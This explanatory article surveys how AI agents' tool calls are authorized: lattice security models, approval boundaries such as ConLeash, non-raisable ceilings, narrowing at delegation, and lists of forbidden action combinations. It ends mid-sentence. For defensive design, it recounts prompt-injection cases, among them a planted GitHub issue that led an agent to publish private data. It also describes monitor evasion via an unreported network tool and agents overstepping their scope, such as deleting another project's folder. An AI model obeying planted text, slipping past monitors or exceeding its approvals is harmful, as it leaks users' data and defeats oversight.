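# Ordering AI agents' actions by authority: lattice security models, budgets and lists of forbidden combinations

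## Agent tool calls, authority and the lattice models of computer security

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by operating other software, such as by searching a mailbox, editing a file or sending a message. Whoever deploys an agent must decide which actions it may take and which it may combine, because two actions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Designers have three main ways to handle combinations. They can list the forbidden ones. They can assign points to every action and limit the total, which is a numerical budget. Or they can rank actions by authority, approve a limit, and let the agent do anything within it. The mathematics of this ranking comes from multilevel security, a body of theory that Bell, LaPadula, Biba and Denning developed in the 1970s, largely for the American military, to keep classified files from people without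 clearance.

### How an agent acts, and why single checks fail

A language model on its own only produces text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that turns it into an agent. An application sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model replies with either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with given arguments. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. Because the application executes the call, it can also refuse it, so this step is the natural place for a guard.

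A session is a period of this work during which the conversation persists, so at the ninth step the model can still see what a tool returned at the second. An agent's authority is the set of effects it can cause, directly or through the tools and credentials it can reach. An agent that can read a stored cloud password has the authority to delete that account's files, even if it has no tool named "delete".

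If the guard checks each call separately, it can approve two calls that together put a private file on the web. It lets the agent read the file because the user wants help with it, and it lets the agent post to the web because the user has a website to maintain. The user need not intend this outcome. Costa and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise a user's emails for a manager, where one planted email tells the agent to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outsider.

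The gap is much older than agents. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) pointed out that most access controls of the day governed immediate access to a file but not where its contents could travel afterwards. Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993) gives an example. Tom lets Dick, but not Harry, read a confidential file. Dick can copy the contents into a new file and, as its creator, let Harry read it. Even if Dick is loyal, a text editor written by Harry could make the copy without Dick's knowledge. Sandhu therefore assumes the worst of programs and treats information as having flowed between two objects whenever a process can read one and write the other. We should be at least as suspicious of a language model that reads emails from strangers.

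Denning cites a proof that it may be undecidable in general whether a given set of access rights will leak, meaning that no algorithm can determine this in advance for every case. She therefore looked for restrictions that would make the question easy to answer, and found that an ordering provides them.

### Orders, joins and ceilings

A partial order is a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Formally, it is a relation, written ≤, with three properties: a ≤ a for every item; if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c; and if a ≤ b and b ≤ a, then a and b are the same item. For example, sets of permissions can be ordered by inclusion. The set {read calendar} is below {read calendar, edit calendar}, but {read calendar} and {send email} are incomparable because neither contains the other.

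The join of two items, a ∨ b, is their least upper bound, the lowest item above both. Sandhu gives the example of a personnel database with salary, medical and educational information. A document that draws on salary and medical data needs a label above both {salary} and {medical}. Both {salary, medical} and {salary, medical, educational} qualify, and the join is {salary, medical} because it is lower. The meet, a ∧ b, is the greatest lower bound of two items. The meet of {salary, medical} and {medical, educational} is {medical}.

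A lattice is a partial order in which every two items have a join and a meet. Many partial orders are not lattices. For example, if the sets {A}, {B}, {A, B, C} and {A, B, D} are ordered by inclusion, {A} and {B} have no join, because the other two sets both lie above them and neither of those is lower than the other. Adding {A, B}, the empty set and {A, B, C, D} makes the order a lattice. Sandhu notes that any partial order can be extended to a lattice in this way, so requiring a lattice adds some labels but excludes no partial order.

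A label is a lattice element that a designer attaches to a piece of data, a tool or a session. A ceiling is a lattice element that a session's authority may not exceed. Under the ceiling {read calendar, send email}, a session may hold either permission or both, but not "edit calendar".

A policy is monotone if removing actions from a permitted set never makes the set forbidden. "Never both read the private file and post to the web" is monotone. Any ceiling on the join of a set of actions is also monotone, because removing actions can't raise the join. A rule that an agent may delete files only if it can also write to the audit log is not monotone, because removing log writing from a permitted set that includes file deletion makes the set forbidden.

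### Labels with two parts

Military labels combine a level with a set of categories, and the same construction suits an office. Let the levels be public < internal < confidential, and let the categories be payroll and health. A label is a pair such as (confidential, {payroll}). One label lies above another only if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. The join of two labels has the higher level and the union of their categories, and the meet has the lower level and the categories they share. The labels form a lattice, the product of the lattice of levels and the lattice of sets of categories. With three levels and four possible sets of categories, it has 3 × 4 = 12 labels.

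| Label a | Label b | Order | Join | Meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (confidential, {payroll}) | (internal, {payroll}) | a above b | (confidential, {payroll}) | (internal, {payroll}) |
| (confidential, {payroll}) | (internal, {health}) | incomparable | (confidential, {payroll, health}) | (internal, { }) |
| (confidential, {payroll}) | (internal, {payroll, health}) | incomparable | (confidential, {payroll, health}) | (internal, {payroll}) |

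A higher level does not make up for a missing category. A confidential payroll clerk has no business with even the mildest health record.

Each new category doubles the number of possible labels, but a lattice may use only a small fraction of them. Sandhu reports a lattice based on common military practice, with four levels and eight categories, that used 21 of its 1,024 possible labels. Another, which Lipner designed for commercial data processing, used nine of 192.

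### Bell and LaPadula: keeping secrets in

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, modelled a computer as a collection of subjects and objects. Subjects are running programs that stand in for users. Objects are data, files and programs. Each carries a classification and a set of need-to-know categories, which is the two-part label just described. The model that grew out of this work has two central rules. In Sandhu's compact version, with λ(x) for the label of x:

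- Simple security property: subject s may read object o only if λ(o) ≤ λ(s).
- *-property (read "star property"): subject s may write object o only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o).

Information can therefore only stay at the same level or move up. An access must satisfy both rules, and an ordinary table of permissions must also allow it.

If the private file has the level confidential and the web has the level public, then under these rules a session at confidential may read the file but not post, and a session at public may post but not read the file. Reading requires the session's level to be at least the file's, and posting requires it to be at most the web's, so a session that did both would need a level s with confidential ≤ s ≤ public. No such level exists. The order therefore rules out a dangerous pair that appears on no list, and it would do the same for any other confidential file and public outlet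 added later, which is most of the appeal of the lattice approach.

The *-property applies to programs, not to the people using them. Sandhu explains that, in the model, a person with a secret clearance is trusted not to put secrets in an unclassified letter, but that person's software might do so. To write an unclassified file, the person has to log in again at the unclassified level. The equivalent for an agent would be a new session that has never contained the confidential material.

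Earlier rules checked a requested access against every object the subject was currently using. In a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell (1974) gave each subject a current security level, so that one comparison could replace many. The same volume exempts "trustworthy" subjects from the *-property if someone has shown that they will not leak information.

Bell and LaPadula also proved a "Basic Security Theorem", which people took as a reason for confidence in the model. McLean's *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985) showed how little the theorem established. McLean reversed the *-property, so that programs could copy secret information into unclassified files (his example was the *Washington Post*), and proved the matching theorem for the reversed version. The theorem shows only that a system stays acceptable if it starts in an acceptable state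 and never takes a step that breaks the rules. No proof of this kind can show whether the rules capture what anyone means by security. The same warning applies to any scheme for ranking an agent's actions.

### Biba: keeping corruption out

The *-property lets an unclassified program write to a secret file, and so damage it, because the model protects secrecy but not accuracy. Sandhu counts creating and destroying as kinds of writing, so the program may also delete the file.

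Biba, in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), took up the other half. His integrity levels reflect the harm to national security that would follow if someone tampered with a piece of information, where Bell and LaPadula's levels reflect the harm from disclosing it. The rules of his "strict integrity" policy then run the opposite way. With ω(x) for the integrity of x, a subject may read an object only if ω(s) ≤ ω(o), and may write it only if ω(o) ≤ ω(s). A program that handles important records may not take in dubious data, and a dubious program may not alter important records. (Biba also considered letting a subject's level sink with whatever it reads, the counterpart of the rising "high-water mark" in confidentiality systems.)

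He added a third rule, for one program calling another: subject s₁ may invoke subject s₂ only if ω(s₂) ≤ ω(s₁). He reasoned that a call changes the state of the program that receives it, and so amounts to a modification. This rule is the closest the classic models come to a rule about tool calls, but it depends only on how the two programs are ranked, not on what the call does.

A designer who wants to protect both confidentiality and integrity should give each its own label. Sandhu shows that if one label serves for both, a subject can read and write only objects with exactly its own label. With separate labels, the integrity order can be inverted so that information flows upward in both orders, and the two combine into a single product lattice. Costa and colleagues use this structure for agents. In their simplest lattice, trusted public data is at the bottom and untrusted confidential data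 is at the top. A session that has reached the top has read confidential data as well as untrusted data that might contain instructions to leak it.

### Denning: why flow should form a lattice

Bell, LaPadula and Biba took their ordered levels from military practice. Denning asked what properties an order needs to describe the flow of information. She wrote A → B for "information in class A may flow into class B", and A ⊕ B for the class of a result that combines information from A and B. In the notation used so far, these are A ≤ B and A ∨ B.

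Her arguments use small programs. If a program copies a into b and then b into c, it has copied a into c. A policy that permits both steps but forbids the direct copy is therefore inconsistent, so the relation must be transitive. For joins, suppose the contents of a and b, whose classes are A and B, may each flow into class C. A program can then copy both into C and multiply the copies there, so C must be allowed to hold a result drawn from both. In symbols, if A ≤ C and B ≤ C, then A ∨ B ≤ C. These conditions give a lattice if the set of classes is finite and has a lowest class for public constants.

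The practical gain is that checking one step at a time becomes sound again. Denning notes that, given transitivity, if every single operation respects the flow relation then so does every sequence of them. The guard that let the private file out was not wrong to look at calls singly. Its mistake was to forget, between one call and the next, what the session had already read. For a process with label p that reads objects a₁ to aₘ and writes objects b₁ to bₙ, the two Bell–LaPadula rules shrink to one line, in which each letter stands for the label of its object:

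a₁ ∨ … ∨ aₘ ≤ p ≤ b₁ ∧ … ∧ bₙ

Everything read must lie at or below the process, and everything written at or above it.

Costa and colleagues apply this to agents almost unchanged. In their basic design, the conversation and every reply the model bases on it are labeled with the join of the labels of all the conversation's messages, because nobody can tell which messages influenced which words. The application compares labels before each tool call. For example, it sends an email only if every recipient has permission to read everything that went into it.

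Information can leak without being copied directly. Denning's example is the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b was not zero beforehand, anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. An agent leaks information in the same way if it reads a health record and then chooses which website to visit based on the diagnosis. Noninterference, a stricter standard from the research institute SRI, requires that no action in one security domain can affect what is later observable in another. Costa and colleagues judge this too restrictive for agents and settle for a weaker guarantee, which covers direct copying of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools.

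Sandhu also describes legitimate policies that break transitivity. An organisation may want to let secret material reach the public through a sanitising program but not directly. Designers usually treat such routes as exceptions outside the lattice.

### From ranking data to ranking actions

All of these models order data and the subjects that handle it. A label records where information came from and who may see it, or how far to trust it. The older theory does not directly provide a way to order actions by authority. Bell and LaPadula mention "access privileges" as one possible reading of their categories, but they attach those categories, too, to subjects and objects.

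The join, or least upper bound, is harder to justify for actions than for data. Denning argued that anything allowed to hold data of class a and data of class b may as well hold both, since a program could combine them there anyway. No comparable argument holds for actions in general. A manager may be willing to let an agent read a customer list, or send mail to strangers, but not do both. Yet in any lattice, if two actions are each at or below a ceiling, so is their join. A single ceiling will therefore allow every combination of actions that it allows individually, unless the order gives the combination a label higher than the join of its parts, or restricts sources and sinks in opposite directions, as Bell and LaPadula's model does.

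### An office agent

A small example helps compare the approaches. A firm gives an agent access to its office systems, which allows eight actions. Three are sources, which bring data into a session, and three are sinks, which send data out of it. The other two change the firm's own files.

| Action | Kind | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Read payroll records | source | salaries and bank details of staff |
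| Read health records | source | sick notes and medical reports |
| Read public pages | source | anything on the open web |
| Send to the accountant | sink | an outside accountant who runs the payroll |
| Send to the doctor | sink | the doctor who advises on staff illness |
| Send to a public website | sink | anyone at all |
| Edit project files | change | documents that staff are working on |
| Delete backups | change | the firm's spare copies of its files |

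Eight actions make 28 pairs and 56 triples. Someone at the firm could check the pairs in an afternoon and mark the bad ones. A hundred tools would make 4,950 pairs, and each new tool would add at least a hundred more. The firm would rather place its actions in an order once and set a limit for each session that automatically excludes the bad pairs. Can limits on an order replace a list of bad pairs?

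## The case for approving a limit and everything below it

The argument for limits starts from a complaint about permission prompts. Most agents ask for permission by tool, so the user can allow the file-search tool once or always. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) argue that "tool identity is a poor proxy for security risk." They describe a user who lets an agent search a sales folder for prices and, tired of prompts, picks "Always Allow". Later in the same task, the agent uses the same tool to search the whole home directory without asking, because the permission applied to the tool and not the folder.

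Their remedy is to compare calls with each other. Searching one folder is a smaller act than searching the disk that contains it, and reading a file is a smaller act than reading and changing it. A user who has approved the larger act does not need to be asked about the smaller one. One approval can therefore cover many calls, including ones nobody foresaw, and the system needs to ask again only when a call exceeds what the user has approved.

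The opposite extreme is to approve one call at a time. *Agenra* (2026) offers permits that each match a single operation with its exact arguments. A permit is used up after one call, even if the tool then fails, so every protected call needs a new one. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is closer to approving a limit. According to *AuthorityLens* (2026), Codex's Ask and Auto modes confine the agent to the same sandbox and differ in who reviews requests to go beyond it.

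### ConLeash: comparing calls in four parts

Li and colleagues built ConLeash for tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between agents and outside software. ConLeash intercepts each tool call and describes it by a four-part boundary.

| Part | Possible values | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Input location (where data comes from) | an exact item, its parent folder, the local machine, the agent's context, the internal network, the external network | exact ≤ parent ≤ local; internal ≤ external; the context stands apart |
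| Output location (where data goes) | the same | the same |
| Taint (whether the data is sensitive) | untainted, tainted | inclusion of sets |
| Effects | read, write, delete, execute code, start another process | inclusion of sets |

One boundary lies below another only if all four of its parts do. If a call has input i, output o, taint t and effects E, and an approved boundary has i′, o′, t′ and E′, the approval covers the call when

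i ≤ i′ and o ≤ o′ and t ⊆ t′ and E ⊆ E′

This is a product order, like the one on two-part military labels, so a harmless destination does not make up for a destructive effect.

The taint part records the session's history, using a single mark where Denning used a lattice of classes. Data is tainted if it comes from a place the user has marked as sensitive, or if the agent made it from tainted data, for example by compressing a file. When the agent runs arbitrary code, ConLeash taints the output whatever the input was, because nobody can tell in advance what the code will do. Taint lets ConLeash stop an agent that reads a salary file and then posts to the web. After the agent reads the file, the text in its context is tainted, and an approval to post untainted text no longer covers the post.

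That single mark loses information. Suppose the office agent from the earlier example has standing approval to read payroll records, to read health records, and to email sensitive text from its context to the accountant. The user gave the last approval with salaries in mind. But an email telling the accountant about someone's illness has the same four parts and the same recipient, so the approval covers it too. Separate categories for payroll and health would distinguish that email from one about salaries.

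ConLeash stores its policy as a set of rules, each pairing a boundary with "allow" or "deny". For a new call, it finds every rule whose boundary lies at or above the call and follows the lowest ones if they agree. If they conflict, or if no rule covers the call, it asks the user. In an example from Li and colleagues, one rule allows the agent to read untainted files in the project folder, and another allows it to read and write untainted files anywhere on the machine. Both cover a request to read one project file, but the first is lower, so ConLeash follows it.

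In one of ConLeash's test cases, the user asks the agent to reply to a product inquiry and gives the standing order "Never send secret data externally." The agent first searches the project's sales folder. ConLeash represents this search as (parent, context, untainted, {read}), finds no rule that covers it, and prompts the user. The user grants lasting approval for that folder, and the next search there goes through without a prompt.

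Then the agent tries to open the project's `.env` file, a file type that often holds passwords. The call's boundary is (parent, context, tainted, {read}). The input, output and effects match the approval, but {tainted} is not a subset of {untainted}, so the approval does not cover the call and ConLeash asks the user again. The file is also outside the sales folder, and the user had limited the approval to that folder. When the agent later tries to email the user's private login key to a competitor, the boundary is (local, external network, tainted, {write}). The standing order forbids that, so ConLeash blocks the call without asking.

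Each prompt offers approvals of different breadth. If the agent wants to read `/project/src/lib/utils.py`, the user can approve that file, everything in `lib`, or everything under `src`. The user can also raise only one of the four parts by a step. ConLeash turns the answer into a new rule, and it can merge two approvals for single files into one for their folder. The limit therefore widens with use. It cannot expire on a schedule because the rule language cannot express "allow for today".

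Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, think arguments are the wrong thing to compare, because an attacker who can steer the model can also choose them. They instead attach labels mainly to tools, according to what a tool acts on, what it does, how serious the effect is, and how private and trustworthy its results are. But unless someone adds a rule that checks the argument, a file-search tool then has the same label wherever it searches, which is the problem Li and colleagues set out to solve.

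### What the ConLeash results measure

To test ConLeash, Li and colleagues had a language model write 984 sessions for 13 real tool servers, including Slack and Gmail, and reviewed the results themselves. ConLeash correctly decided 98.2% of the 3,538 calls in these sessions and flagged all 1,440 that went beyond an earlier approval. It did less well with standing orders, blocking 86.4% of the single-server sessions that broke one and 73.9% of the multi-server sessions that did. Some of these orders depended on facts that the four parts leave out. To enforce "never add external attendees to calendar events", for example, the system has to know which email addresses belong to the company.

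Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. Of 1,435 calls, 291 crossed a boundary the user had approved, and ConLeash caught 278 of them (95.5%). A plain "Always Allow" for each tool caught none. Claude Code's Auto mode, in which a model judges the risk of each call, caught six. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, Auto mode looks for calls that are dangerous in themselves and does not track what the user approved earlier. In one session, it let an agent working on one project delete a folder belonging to another project.

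These figures depend on what counts as a correct answer. For the 984 written sessions, Li and colleagues derived the answers by running ConLeash's own decision procedure on the labels. For the real sessions, they marked crossings using their own definition of a boundary. The results therefore show that the software enforces its order faithfully, but not that the order ranks calls as a careful user would.

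A user who approves a limit may not mean to approve everything below it. Li and colleagues give going from the local machine to the external network as an example of widening one part by a step. If that is a step up in the order, a user who lets the agent read untainted data from any website also lets it read every untainted file on the disk, which few people would expect.

Many of the errors arose before the comparison, when a language model translated each call into the four parts and sometimes gave similar calls different labels. The translation took 4.69 seconds per call, and the comparison took 8.2 milliseconds.

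The user study comes closer to testing the order itself. Sixteen people did tasks with ConLeash and with ordinary tool-level prompts. They chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompts, and 15 of them preferred ConLeash. Thirteen had said beforehand that they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away, a habit that does less harm when the approval covers one folder instead of a whole tool.

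Participants also read four short stories in which an "Always Allow" led to a call that was higher in one of the four parts (scope, destination, sensitivity or effect). Most had not expected the outcome, and the median level of concern was 5 out of 5 for every story. So people do seem to mind such increases. The approach also requires that people who approve a boundary are content with everything below it. The nearest evidence is participants' rating of how comfortable they felt that later calls would stay within what they intended, which had a median of 5 for ConLeash and 3 for the ordinary prompts. Nobody showed them calls from below an approved boundary and asked which ones they would have refused.

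### A ceiling that the agent cannot raise

In ConLeash, the limit rises whenever the user agrees to raise it, and users are often in a hurry. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose a limit that stays where the user first set it. The paper addresses agents that change while holding a permission, by storing memories, acquiring tools or starting sub-agents. For example, a user might let a coding agent investigate a failed test, and a week later the agent might still have that permission but also a new tool that connects to the internet.

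They call a permission a lease. A lease names a goal, a phase of the task, a set of resources, a set of effect types, and the number of protected actions that the agent may take. One lease is at or below another if its goal and phase are the same or narrower, its two sets are subsets of the other's, and its number is no larger. The meet of two leases takes the narrower value of each part. Suppose two leases for the office agent have the same goal and phase:

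- Lease 1 covers the payroll records, the accountant's mailbox and the project files, with the effects read and send, for 20 actions.
- Lease 2 covers the payroll records, the accountant's mailbox and the health records, with the effects read, send and edit, for 10 actions.

Their meet allows up to 10 actions, each a read or a send, on the payroll records and the accountant's mailbox. The scheme needs no joins because it never adds two leases together.

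The user fixes a ceiling and a starting lease somewhere below it. As the task goes on, the system may propose a different lease. A lower one takes effect at once. Any other change, including a sideways move to an incomparable lease, requires evidence of a kind that the user specified at the start, such as a record of passed tests. In both cases a monitor outside the agent takes the meet of the proposal and the ceiling:

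new lease = proposed lease ∧ ceiling

Even perfect evidence cannot lift the agent above the ceiling. Only a new grant from the user can do that.

Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that the evidence offers little protection against an attacker. An agent that runs its own tests can produce its own record of success, so a hijacked agent may be able to raise its authority to the ceiling. The security guarantee is therefore only the ceiling, and the evidence rule just makes ordinary accidents less likely. A tighter guarantee requires something the agent cannot produce itself, such as a human signature. They also expect leases to drift up to the ceiling and stay there unless the system regularly takes back unused authority.

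A separate list covers the changes to the agent that leave the permission in force. If the operator switches to another company's model and the list does not include that change, the monitor suspends the permission, even if the agent has stayed well below its ceiling.

Their main result is a non-amplification theorem. It states that every protected effect of a run falls within the scope of some ceiling that the user issued, however much the agent has changed in the meantime. The theorem rests on six assumptions:

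- The monitor sees every action that has a protected effect.
- The monitor never underestimates what the agent is able to do.
- The monitor admits an action only under a lease that is currently valid.
- A sub-agent's lease is at or below the meet of its parent's lease and the needs of its subtask, and chains of delegation are finite.
- The agent cannot alter the monitor.
- One lease must justify the whole of an action, so the agent cannot pool two leases.

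The proof is a chain of inclusions. The effects of an admitted action are among those the agent can cause under its lease. The monitor's estimate includes all of those effects, the lease's scope includes the estimate, and the ceiling's scope includes the lease's scope.

The second assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Zhang and Zhang describe a system that loads a network tool without informing the monitor. The agent then calls its test program, which it has permission to run, and the program sends its output to an outside server. The monitor applied its rules correctly, but to an outdated record of what the agent could do, and the agent can repeat this indefinitely. If an agent may run arbitrary programs, no monitor can calculate exactly what the agent can do. The monitor has to overestimate the agent's abilities, so it will refuse some harmless work.

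Zhang and Zhang report no experiments and offer no general method for choosing the ceiling. Their theorem covers effects one at a time, so it does not rule out the office agent combining two permitted actions to publish the salaries. A later section proves that single ceilings have this limitation in general. Zhang and Zhang recommend adding information-flow labels wherever secrecy matters.

### Narrowing authority at each delegation

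Meets are especially useful when one agent hands work to another. In Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, an agent's scope consists of permitted resources, permitted types of action, permitted classes of data, and prohibited pairs of action types. A sub-agent's scope is the meet of its parent's scope and the scope of its own role. For the first three parts the meet is the intersection. For the prohibited pairs it is the union, since a longer list of prohibitions leaves less authority. The office agents can illustrate this, with each action as its own type:

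| Scope | Permitted actions | Prohibited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agent | read payroll, read public pages, send to accountant, send to public website | read payroll + send to public website |
| Payroll role | read payroll, read health records, send to accountant | read health records + send to accountant |
| Payroll sub-agent (the meet) | read payroll, send to accountant | both pairs |

Neither prohibition affects this sub-agent, because each includes an action the sub-agent doesn't have. Both stay on the list anyway, and no agent further down the chain can remove them.

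Muruaga also proves that potential damage cannot grow along the chain. Each resource has a damage score, and the agents in the chain draw on a shared damage budget. The resources that a sub-agent can still use within that budget are always among those that its parent could use. This holds only if the sub-agent inherits the amount already used instead of starting with a fresh budget.

Muruaga assumed that the agent was already compromised and inserted the attacker's tool call directly into its run. Across the four domains of AgentDojo, a test suite for attacks on agents, attempts to send data out succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the defence and in none with it. The defence also lowered the share of legitimate tasks that the agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human approved high-impact actions and by 13.9 when the system refused them. On InjecAgent, another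 test suite, 60.4% of the attacks that aimed at direct harm still succeeded because they needed only one action, which was within scope.

Several other designs narrow authority in the same way. In an example from *DelegateGuard* (2026), a lead agent may read and rework a confidential contract and send the result to the user or to internal destinations. It can create a formatting agent that may send only to the user, but if it tries to add an outside web address, the attempt fails before the formatting agent starts work. In *MasDrift* (2026), a language model proposes restrictions for each handoff, while ordinary code copies the parent's rules unchanged and adds the new ones, so a mistake by the model cannot widen authority. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) treats such narrowing as established practice, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) more cautiously calls it an intuition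 that a few early sources share.

All of these designs depend on determining when one scope is narrower than another, which often requires knowing what the scopes mean. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives the example that "read customer case 123" is narrower than "read all support records". A computer can establish this only if someone has specified that case 123 is a support record. *AOS* leaves the comparison to each deployment, and *Overlaying Governance* (2026) likewise concludes that the ordering depends on the domain. Numerical limits also need care when a parent starts several sub-agents at once. Each sub-agent's budget could fit within what the parent has left even though their sum did not, so *AOS* requires the combined budgets to fit.

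### Merging rules from several authors

In a company, several people may write rules for the same agent. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) puts a checkpoint between the agent and the company's data. The data's owner sets the maximum access, and whoever builds the agent can only narrow it. When several restrictions apply to a call, the checkpoint takes the strictest verdict (deny, hold for approval, or permit), requires every search condition to be true, uses the smallest cap on the number of records, and returns only the fields all restrictions allow.

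Each of these operations is a meet, and the meet of several items is the same regardless of their order. Millstone and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, the order in which rules match makes no difference, adding a restriction never gives the agent more authority, and the builder's rules never exceed the owner's maximum. Masking sensitive phrases in free text does not fit this pattern, because two masks may hide different things without either being stricter. The checkpoint therefore applies masks in a fixed order.

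They ran 3,621 trials with four models on imitations of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. A trial failed if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or the agent made a forbidden change. Failures fell from 57.6% among agents that had only written instructions to 0.2% among agents that also had the checkpoint. The share of tasks completed fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. Some of that loss was intended, since 12 of the 71 tasks asked for something the checkpoint was supposed to refuse or hold. Only five tasks should have passed through untouched, so the trials are weak evidence of how often the checkpoint would obstruct everyday work.

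A few secrets still leaked because the agent combined what it learned from calls that were each within the limit. In four trials, it worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual format. In another, it searched on the hidden address field and inferred its contents from the number of matches.

### Why ConLeash also has deny rules

Users need ConLeash's standing orders, which override every approval, because approving a limit is not enough. One reason is that the limit grows with each answer. An order such as "never send the W-2 file to others" protects a tax document however carelessly the user approves later requests.

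Another reason is that permission passes down the order, since someone who allows an agent to read and write has also allowed it to read. Prohibition should pass up the order, because someone who forbids writing has also forbidden reading and writing together. ConLeash's closest-rule test covers only rules at or above the call, so it misses a rule against {write} when the call has the effects {read, write}, because that rule lies below the call. The test also lets a narrow approval override a broad prohibition. ConLeash avoids both problems by checking standing orders separately, regardless of which rule is closest.

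Supporters of limits concede that ordering calls can show which of two is smaller, but not which are unacceptable at any size. Muruaga concedes more, because *Bounded Agents* includes a list of prohibited pairs, the kind of list that limits were meant to replace. The list is short because its entries are types of action, not tools. A set of 32 office tools needed seven prohibited pairs and eight longer sequences. But the list has to be complete. When Muruaga removed one pair, the success rate of data-stealing attacks on InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%.

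## The case for listing prohibited combinations

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed in *GitHub MCP Exploited* how a stranger's text on a public page could make an agent publish private files. The experiment used GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in public or private repositories and where anyone can file an "issue", such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers set up a public repository with a Pacman game, several private ones with personal information, and an agent running Claude 4 Opus that could reach all of them through GitHub's official tool server. Then they filed an issue on the game. The issue, which the software developer Willison quotes in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, said that the game's author lacked recognition and asked the reader to go through all the author's repositories and add a chapter about the author.

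The user asked the agent only to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted one, opened the private repositories, and put what it found into a proposed change to the public game, where anyone could see it. It disclosed the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America, and the user's salary.

None of the tools was faulty, and the user wanted the agent to be able to read issues, read private code and propose changes. Invariant Labs therefore concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching its server. Supporters of lists argue that if the harm comes from a combination of actions, the policy should prohibit that combination and still allow each action on its own. A single ceiling on authority would have to block one of the three actions entirely, including its harmless uses.

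Invariant Labs offered a sample rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. A monitor compares each repository call with the earlier ones and stops the agent if it switches repositories. The rule takes a few lines and covers every pair of repositories, including future ones. It is also blunt, since it stops an agent from comparing two public repositories. In August 2025, GitHub instead began scanning agents' tool calls on public repositories for passwords and keys (GitHub, 2025). Such a scan would probably have missed a salary mentioned in ordinary prose.

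### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) describes three conditions that together leave an agent open to this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Language models follow instructions in the text they receive and can't reliably tell who wrote them, so a stranger's text can direct the agent to fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one condition prevents this, because the stranger then has nothing to steal, no way to instruct the agent, or no way to get the data out. Willison does not trust filters that claim to stop 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security.

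The trifecta is a combination of properties, and a single tool can have all of them. A list of forbidden tool pairs would have missed the GitHub case because, as Willison points out, one server had all three properties. Listing properties instead of tools also keeps the list short. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, examined 12,230 publicly available tools and confirmed 487 that bring in outside text, 406 that read private data and 190 that send data out. Choosing one of each gives about 38 million combinations, and a single rule about the three properties covers them all.

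Zhao and colleagues built ten such chains and attacked each one ten times. Nine leaked data, in between one and eight of the ten attempts. The chain that never leaked joined tools with little in common, including one for work plans and one for naming music collections. In a second test, with one chain and three styles of planted text, every attack on GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed, while attacks on DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually succeeded. A combination therefore gives an attacker an opportunity, but how often the attack succeeds also depends on the model.

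Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the trifecta into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect planted instructions, an agent may have at most two of these properties in a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates externally.

Property C is wider than Willison's third condition, because it includes actions such as deleting a file. (The same rule can be written as a numerical budget, with one point for each property and a limit of two.) Meta gives an example of each permitted pair:

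| Pair | Agent | How the designer restricts the third property |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | travel assistant | a person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent visits only web addresses from trusted sources |
| A and C | web research assistant | the browser runs in a sandbox without the user's saved sessions, and the agent has little private data |
| B and C | internal coding agent | a filter removes material from untrusted authors |

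An agent that needs all three must either start a new session with an empty context or have approval from a person or some other reliable check. Meta also allows some switches within a session. For example, an agent might browse the web first and then gain access to internal systems if it permanently loses the ability to communicate. Planted text may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send anything out.

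Meta warns that the rule does not address agents' own mistakes, excessive privileges, or lesser effects of planted text, such as a false answer. People may also approve a request without reading it. The rule would let the office agent read payroll records and post to a public website, as long as it never reads anything from strangers, because it would then have only properties B and C. But one mistaken post could publish everyone's salary.

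*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a leak without an attacker. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease to a calendar, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and explains why in its email to colleagues.

The firm therefore needs entries of its own as well as the general rule. A reasonable list has five of the 28 possible pairs:

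- read payroll records and send to the doctor
- read payroll records and send to a public website
- read health records and send to the accountant
- read health records and send to a public website
- edit project files and delete backups

The last pair involves no secret. The agent could spoil a document and then destroy the only good copy.

### How often failures need several tools

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looked for such failures in 20 popular open-source agent applications. The program worked backwards from the most dangerous operations in each tool's code, such as running a command or querying a database, to find other tools that could feed text into them. It then wrote requests that led the agent through each chain and checked whether hostile text reached the dangerous operation. In one chain, an agent searches the web for a software fix, downloads a file, saves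 it and runs it. Each step suits the task, but together they let a stranger run code on the user's machine.

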